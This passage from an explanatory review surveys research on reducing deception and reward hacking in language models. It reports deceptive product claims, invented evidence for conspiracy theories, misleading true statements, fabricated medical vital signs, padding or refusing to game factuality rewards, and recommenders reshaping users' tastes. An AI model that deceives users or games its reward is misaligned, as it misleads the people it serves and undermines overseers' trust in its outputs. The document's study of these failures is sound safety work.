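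They tested this with a small Llama model and up to 512 candidates. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and then at 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
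| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tests, although the small network had trained only on school mathematics. On the two harder tests, the system did best when it picked the most ordinary reply without using the reward model. The reward model ranked one long solution with a wrong answer and the wrong format near the top of 1,000 candidates, but the penalty moved it to 996th. The method detects unusual replies rather than false ones, so it would also penalize a correct reply in an unfamiliar style.

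Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule with a mathematical guarantee. The system sorts the N candidates by score and picks one at random from the top N/M. With 20 candidates and M = 4, it picks from the five highest-scoring. Here ε is how often the reward model and the true preference disagree about which of two ordinary replies is better. The guarantee for ordinary best-of-N includes an error term that grows roughly as Nε. For the new rule the term is Mε, so drawing more candidates doesn't increase it.

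In the example with the worthless top 5 percent, choosing from the top quarter of a very large number of candidates gives an average quality of 0.68, better than any ordinary best-of-N. But choosing from the top tenth gives only 0.46, because half of those replies are worthless, so the developer still has to choose M well. Sriraman and Block also prove that ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal when measured by how often the chosen reply would beat an ordinary one in a comparison. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual method where extra candidates aren't a concern. Their results are purely theoretical.

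### When the score is right about the wrong thing

All of these limits address errors in the score. They don't help when a reward model correctly predicts the target reaction but a false reply produces it. If users approve of the bakery's false total, a developer who runs HedgeTune with actual approval as the measure of quality will find that more candidates always raise approval. The penalty for unusual replies doesn't help either, because praise that the model writes in one draw out of ten isn't unusual.

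With a very large number of candidates, best-of-N would almost always send the false praise, while choosing at random from the top quarter would send it 40 percent of the time. False praise makes up 10 percent of the candidates, all of it in the top 25 percent, so this is still four times the rate without selection. Softened best-of-N among the four bakery replies follows the same formula as the earlier RL example, so with τ = 0.2 it still sends the false praise more than half the time.

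HedgeTune is more useful if the trusted measure is accuracy instead of approval. If approval and accuracy are negatively correlated, as in one of the earlier examples, every extra candidate lowers expected accuracy, so the best N is 1. Khalaf and colleagues also found in their experiments that no selection was best when the score always conflicted with true quality. The developer would at least know to stop selecting by that score, but would still need a different one to find accurate replies.

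### Telling the model to use only accurate information

Filters and limits can only be used to select among candidates the model has already written, whereas an instruction changes what it writes. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction to be accurate as part of four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

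Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a model that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false, so arguing for them usually meant promoting a falsehood. In the first two studies, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, the instructions required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

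| Study | Model | Belief change, arguing for | Belief change, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two studies, promotion and debunking changed average belief about equally. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations, the same rate as the version without safeguards. With the accuracy instruction, promotion lost more than 60 percent of its effect, while debunking was about as effective as before.

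Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions. In 14.8 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it refused or ended up arguing against the theory while presenting accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, promotion raised belief by nearly 8 points, 64 percent of its effect in Study 2. By these figures, the lack of invented evidence and the failures to promote the theory each account for roughly half of the drop.

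The comparison has some weaknesses. Study 3 used a separate sample instead of randomly assigning participants to have the instruction or not, and its participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in Study 2. The researchers didn't preregister Study 3 separately, and they call its results exploratory. Since the new instructions both withdrew the permission to invent evidence and demanded accuracy, the study can't show how much each change contributed.

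The fourth study tested newer models, again allowing them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Claude was the most persuasive and also the most truthful, with 40.7 percent of its claims for the theories false, compared with 82.1 percent for Grok and 88.6 percent for Gemini. This fits the UK political experiments, in which false claims did not make models more persuasive.

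The researchers also told GPT-5.2 to promote the theories, but it did so in only 21.4 percent of conversations and usually argued against them. Only 3.6 percent of its claims were false, and belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points. The model OpenAI built usually resisted this instruction without any help from the researchers, but a developer can't assume that other models will.

Users' reactions would have been a poor safeguard. In the first two studies, people rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and found it less adversarial than the debunking one. Across all four studies, however, overall ratings favored debunking in conversations where the model followed its instructions. Immediate corrections worked well. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, participants in Study 1 believed the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start.

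In Study 4, debunking reduced the share of participants who said they would publicly post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points, whereas no model's promotion of the theory raised that share by more than 8.8 points. A reward model trained on intended posts might therefore favor the truth more than one trained on belief change, at least on this subject.

### True claims that mislead

Even with the accuracy instruction, promotion raised belief by 4.6 points. The few false claims that remained do not fully explain this, since belief rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of Study 3's promoting conversations with the most accurate claims. In the corresponding quarters of Studies 1 and 2, it rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as in those studies overall. The model could select suspicious facts, leave out their context, or place true statements side by side to suggest a false conclusion,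 which Costello and colleagues call paltering.

A filter that checks one claim at a time would pass most of these arguments, just as it passes reply (d). To catch them, the filter must also check the conclusion they support. That would have been possible for most of these theories, since the automated fact-check rated 91 percent of them false. Reply (d) is harder to catch because it omits revenue and so has no false conclusion to check. To reject it, the system must identify the error in the plan and predict that the user will still believe the wrong figure after reading the reply.

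## Constraints applied during training

Training can make bad replies rarer, which leaves fewer for a filter or reranker to catch after the model has written them. But reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens whatever the score rewards, so a developer has to change the score or how training uses it.

### Feedback after the outcome

When users rate a conversation as it ends, their ratings partly reflect how well they expect things to turn out. Someone who has just chosen a television on a chatbot's advice is pleased because they expect the television to do what the chatbot said it would, so the chatbot can raise its rating by raising expectations.

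In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delayed the rating until after the outcome. To avoid exposing real people to bad purchases, they used a language model to simulate that outcome, a method they call hindsight simulation. They tested it with small Llama models that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses.

In the shopping version, the chatbot saw the prices and eight features of three items. The customer could not see the features but needed one of them, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes wanted the cheapest item that had it. A larger Llama model played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy at each, and picked the store whose service it preferred. In the hindsight version, the customer learned whether the items it had bought had the feature it needed before choosing between the stores.

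The team also scored each decision by its value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an item without the required feature scored −1. The score for buying a suitable item was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable one scored 1.

| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Actual value (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
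| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After learning whether the purchase was suitable | 0.41 | +0.18 |

Because the worst possible value is −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71 percent of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. The chatbot had learned to claim that items had features they didn't have.

The team then tested two versions of a newer Llama model on 200 people, who asked about a product, decided whether to buy it, and rated the service before and after learning the outcome.

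| Outcome | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would conclude that the two chatbots were equally good. The purchases were hypothetical, though, and people chose from a fixed set of questions with prewritten answers.

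Hindsight works because the simulator isn't given the conversation, so the simulated television has the same resolution however much the chatbot exaggerates. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot model also served as the simulator, the trained chatbot's advice still had a positive value of 0.12. The benefit extended beyond shopping. Without further training, the average score on a set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

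The method fails when the outcome stays hidden. In one test, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, one priced at $950 and the other at $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight said only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so the customer would have been satisfied and never learned that they could have saved $180. Showing customers the features of all three models before they gave feedback brought satisfaction closer to actual value, but real shoppers rarely see all that information.

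Late consequences are a similar problem. Suppose each month's outcomes are worth between 0 and 1 to the user, and each month counts 10 percent less than the one before. The total is then at most 10. By a result that Liang and colleagues prove, comparing two chatbots after *N* further months can misstate the difference in their value by up to

$$\frac{0.9^{N+1}}{1-0.9}$$

This is 3.1 after ten months and 0.05 after fifty.

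Hindsight would probably have stopped Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot from lying, since customers would have rated it after arriving at the theater. It could also catch reply (d) in the bakery example, which would pass a truth filter, because the user would give feedback after the bank found the error in the revenue. It offers much less protection against political persuasion, since someone who changes their mind about a tax policy because of an invented statistic may never experience anything that reveals the error.

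### Rewards for supported claims

When no later outcome would show that a claim is false, a developer can check the claim against evidence during training and reward the model if it is correct. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tried to reproduce five methods of this kind but could not fully reproduce any of them.

| Method | What it rewards | What held up | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
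| FLAME | A high share of supported claims, and following instructions | More accurate biographies | No loss of helpfulness |
| FactAlign | Replies and sentences that a fact-check rates well | The released model's gain | The gain after retraining without part of the original data |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, and admitting ignorance | With supervised training first, the model did not start refusing everything | The reported level of reward |
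| FactGRPO | A high share of supported claims, detail and relevance | None of the main gains, with a tenth of the original training | Gains in both accuracy and detail |
| FAITH | Correct short answers, adjusted for what the model seems to know | Gains on two of four question sets | Gains on the other two, and appropriate refusals |

The researchers then trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and gave all five versions the same tests. None clearly beat the untrained model overall. The only meaningful gain was on biographies, where FactGRPO raised the combined score for accuracy and completeness from 0.325 to 0.342 when irrelevant claims were excluded. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the untrained model answered 42 percent of questions correctly, compared with 23 percent for FactGRPO and 17 percent for FAITH.

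The formulas show how a model can earn these rewards without becoming more accurate. The main part of FactGRPO's reward is

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

where *T* is the number of claims in a reply and *S* is the number that the evidence supports. A reply with 4 supported claims out of 5 earns 0.67, and one with 16 out of 20 earns 0.76, although both are 80 percent accurate. Adding true statements about something else is one way to reach 20.

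About 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, at the low end of the 36 to 46 percent range for methods that wrote long answers. The formula rewards padding, but this comparison doesn't show that training increased it.

FAITH trains a model on short answers to factual questions, and the resulting model often answered in a single word even when asked for a biography. Its biographies contained 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12 for the untrained model. They had the highest share of supported claims of any version, mostly because they made so few claims.

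KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right earns 3*p* − 1 on average by answering, so answering scores better than declining only when *p* is above two thirds. This rule suits a model that can estimate its own chances of being right, but a model that is rarely right can score well by declining almost everything. Training collapsed into refusals when the researchers used the released learning rate or skipped the initial supervised training. The released model improved on a set of hard questions, but it declined most of them, and the score excluded refusals.

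The researchers trained each method only once on the shared model, using small budgets, so the results don't rule out that rewarding supported claims could work. They suggest crediting only claims that are both supported and relevant. That would remove the incentive for padding, but reply (d) would still score well because its praise for the plan's layout is true and on topic.

### Penalties for misleading the listener

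A reward for supported claims examines the reply, so it misses what the listener concludes from it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured the conclusion instead. In their main task, a model playing a seller tries to get a buyer to visit a house. The seller knows five facts: the house is small, has a garage and a basement, has no backyard, and is in a noisy neighborhood. A language model reads the conversation and estimates what the buyer believes about each one. The team's measure, belief misalignment, is

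$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(\left|\phi_i - b_i^{\text{after}}\right| - \left|\phi_i - b_i^{\text{before}}\right|\right)$$

where *n* is the number of messages from the seller, *φ* is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and *b* is the buyer's belief that it is present. A positive result means that the buyer ended up further from the truth.

Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were. Their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with how much beliefs had changed, whether toward the truth or away from it (0.74), or with the number of false statements (0.61).

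The team then used the measure as a penalty while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play the seller. The table shows belief misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Seller | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard chat version of the same model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitating a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
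| RL for task success alone (with an algorithm called KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| RL with the penalty (with an algorithm called PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The 77.6 percent reduction in the paper's abstract compares the last row with the chat version. This percentage depends on where the rescaling puts zero, because the original measure can be negative. The comparison still clearly favors the penalty, but success fell by about a quarter. Honesty may not have caused this drop, because the version trained by RL for success alone did no better. Imitation reduced misalignment less but kept success at its original level.

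Telling models to be honest was less reliable. With that instruction, the score for Google's Gemma improved from 0.48 to 0.33 (lower is better), but the score for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model worsened from 0.67 to 0.75.

When the buyer's distance from the truth is summed over several facts, true statements can offset lies. Suppose the buyer starts at 0.5 on each of five facts, for a total distance of 2.5. The seller correctly mentions the garage and the basement but falsely says that the neighborhood is quiet, and the buyer believes all three statements. The total falls to 2.0, so the conversation counts as informative, although the buyer may care only about noise. Weighting the facts by their importance to the buyer would help.

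Omissions can also go unpenalized. If a buyer wrongly assumes there is a backyard and the seller never mentions it, the buyer stays just as wrong, which adds nothing to the score. But correcting the assumption lowers the score, so training still favors the correction. In the bakery example, this gives (b) an advantage over (d) that rewards for true claims don't provide.

The measure also depends on a trusting listener. A skeptical buyer might disbelieve a lie, and the seller would escape the penalty. A buyer who reads too much into small cues could draw a false conclusion from an honest remark, such as assuming that a house has many bedrooms because the seller truthfully said it has many bathrooms. The team kept the five facts independent to avoid such cases, and it acknowledges that its measures may miss misleading framing. Real conversations rarely come with a list of facts, so a developer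 would first have to decide which beliefs to track.

### Correcting an imperfect judge

Experts can judge replies better than an automated judge can, but they can review only a few replies. The usual practice is to have experts label a sample of what the model currently writes, use the labels to correct the judge, and then train the model with it. This fails if the judge overrates a kind of reply that the model rarely produces, because the sample will probably miss it and training will then make it common.

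Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, choose the sample differently. They prove that the loss from training on the corrected judge, compared with training on the true score, is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot C \cdot V$$

Here β is the strength of the training (1/λ in the earlier RL formula), and *V* is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error on the labelled sample. *C* is the largest ratio between how often a reply could appear after training and how often it appears in the labelled sample. For example, if a type of reply makes up one in a thousand labelled replies but could make up a third of replies after training, *C* is at least 333.

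To keep *C* small, the team considers every true score within a set distance of the judge's score. For each reply, they find the highest probability that training on any of those scores could give it, then sample replies in proportion to that number. They call this envelope sampling. If a reply has probability *p* after training on the uncorrected judge, its number is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-\beta\sigma}}$$

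where *σ* is how far the true score of that reply may differ from the judge's. In practice, they can train a model on the uncorrected judge, let it write replies, and keep the rarer ones more often.

The researchers tested the method on 58 trivia questions. For each one, a simulated user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and a Qwen model, given a factual note, chose between that answer and the correct one. The judge was the same model, instructed to reward agreement. They calculated the effect of training directly from the RL formula.

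| Training | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| On the uncorrected judge | 37.7% |
| After correcting the judge with 256 ordinary labels | 33.5% |
| After correcting the judge with 256 envelope labels | 2.1% |

With β = 4, as in the test, a judge who scores the wrong answer 0.74 points higher multiplies its odds by about 19. Ordinary sampling almost always produced the correct answer, so the experts hardly ever saw a wrong one. With σ = 3, the formula gives both answers numbers close to 1 even when one is quite rare, so envelope sampling picked each about half the time. Envelope sampling took about 450 draws to collect a label for all 116 answers, compared with more than 14,000 for ordinary sampling.

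This experiment tested only the choice of labels, because each label replaced the judge's score with the truth. A second experiment was closer to real use. A small model wrote medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge gave 18 points out of 18 to a note that listed figures for five vital signs, including a blood pressure of 120/80, although the doctor had said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal.

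GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician, supplying the labels and evaluating the results. Over training, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 percent with ordinary labels, but fell to 1.0 percent with envelope labels.

The paper prints the instructions for only one run. In that run, both sets of instructions limited credit to vital signs from the conversation, but only the set based on envelope labels specified zero points for fabricated numbers. That difference may explain part of the result, although the paper did not test it separately.

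Labelling replies from the model trained on the uncorrected judge, without favoring the rarer ones, often works about as well as envelope sampling. At an intermediate stage of training on medical notes, severe fabrication appeared in 29 of 192 notes with ordinary labels, 4 with envelope labels and 1 with this simpler method. In the trivia test, the simpler method reached 4.8 percent wrong answers after 256 labels. Envelope sampling did clearly better in a numerical simulation where the judge overrated several kinds of bad output by different amounts, because the simpler method kept finding the worst kind and missed the others.

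Either way, as with the trusted measure in HedgeTune, the labels have to record whether an answer is true, not whether users liked it.

### Removing the reward for changing the user

The last approach keeps the same score but counts only some of a reply's effects toward it. A recommendation, for example, can lead to clicks by two routes. On the first, the system shows an article, and the user finds it interesting and clicks. On the second, the article changes her tastes so that she is easier to please, and she clicks more next month. Ordinary RL rewards both routes. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reward only the first.

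They call something like a person's tastes or political views "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to manipulate. Let *a* be the system's action, *Z* the delicate part of the world, and *R* the reward. Ordinary training maximizes the first of these quantities, and a path-specific objective maximizes the second:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(a, Z_a)\right] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[R(a, Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

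*Z_a* is how the user's tastes would develop after the system's actual choice, and *Z_ā* is how they would have developed after some default choice. The system can still take the user's present tastes into account, but it gets no extra reward for changing them.

In the earlier example of celebrity feuds, a ranker that planned ten sessions ahead got the user hooked on feuds because this led to 72 clicks, compared with 50 for varied posts. If training calculates the reward as though her tastes had stayed the same, ten sessions of feuds count as only 40 clicks (4 each), so varied posts get the higher reward.

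The default can come from simulating a policy that the designer trusts, from a rule for how tastes usually change, or from holding tastes fixed. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Tastes drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random. The method removes the system's incentive to change users but doesn't prevent the change, so it is safe only if the changes a system causes without that incentive are harmless.

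A system trained with a path-specific objective can also exploit a change it caused by accident. In a toy example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way, but if a random error makes it push the person, it uses the short path. Likewise, a companion chatbot that made a user dependent by accident might exploit the dependence.

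The designer also has to specify the causal routes, which is difficult even in a recommender system. No experiment can show the same user both with changed tastes and with the tastes she would otherwise have had, so the designer has to estimate effects over several steps using a simulation or further assumptions. Tastes and beliefs are hard to observe, and deciding which ones are delicate is a moral choice.

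The largest problem for a chatbot is that teaching and manipulation can both work by changing the user's beliefs. Reply (b) helps the baker only by changing what the baker believes about revenue. A designer who treated all beliefs as delicate would remove the reward for correcting that error along with the reward for deceiving the user. It might work better to remove the reward only for effects that come through emotional dependence and keep it for effects that come through beliefs about checkable facts, but flattery and guilt can influence both the dependence and the beliefs.

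### What each method needs to know

| Method | What the developer must know | Where this is feasible | Where it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight simulation | What happens after the user acts | Purchases and bookings | Political opinions |
| Rewards for supported claims | Which claims the evidence supports, and which matter | Answers from a given document | Judgments, and omissions |
| Belief-based penalties | The relevant facts, and what the listener believes | A sale with a short list of facts | Open-ended conversation |
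| Envelope sampling | The true quality of a few well-chosen replies | Medical notes that an expert can check | Questions on which experts disagree |
| Path-specific objectives | How a reply affects the user, and which changes should earn nothing | Simulated recommenders | Advice that works by changing beliefs |

A developer can combine some of these methods. Envelope sampling requires a few trusted labels but doesn't specify where they come from, so a shop could collect them by asking customers a month after the purchase, when they know whether the product did what the chatbot claimed. Users of a political chatbot have no comparable point at which they find out whether its claims were true, so its developer would have to rely on checking claims and testing what people believe afterwards. Fact-checking covers little of what matters for a companion chatbot, and its developer would need to follow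 users for months to learn how the replies affect their dependence.
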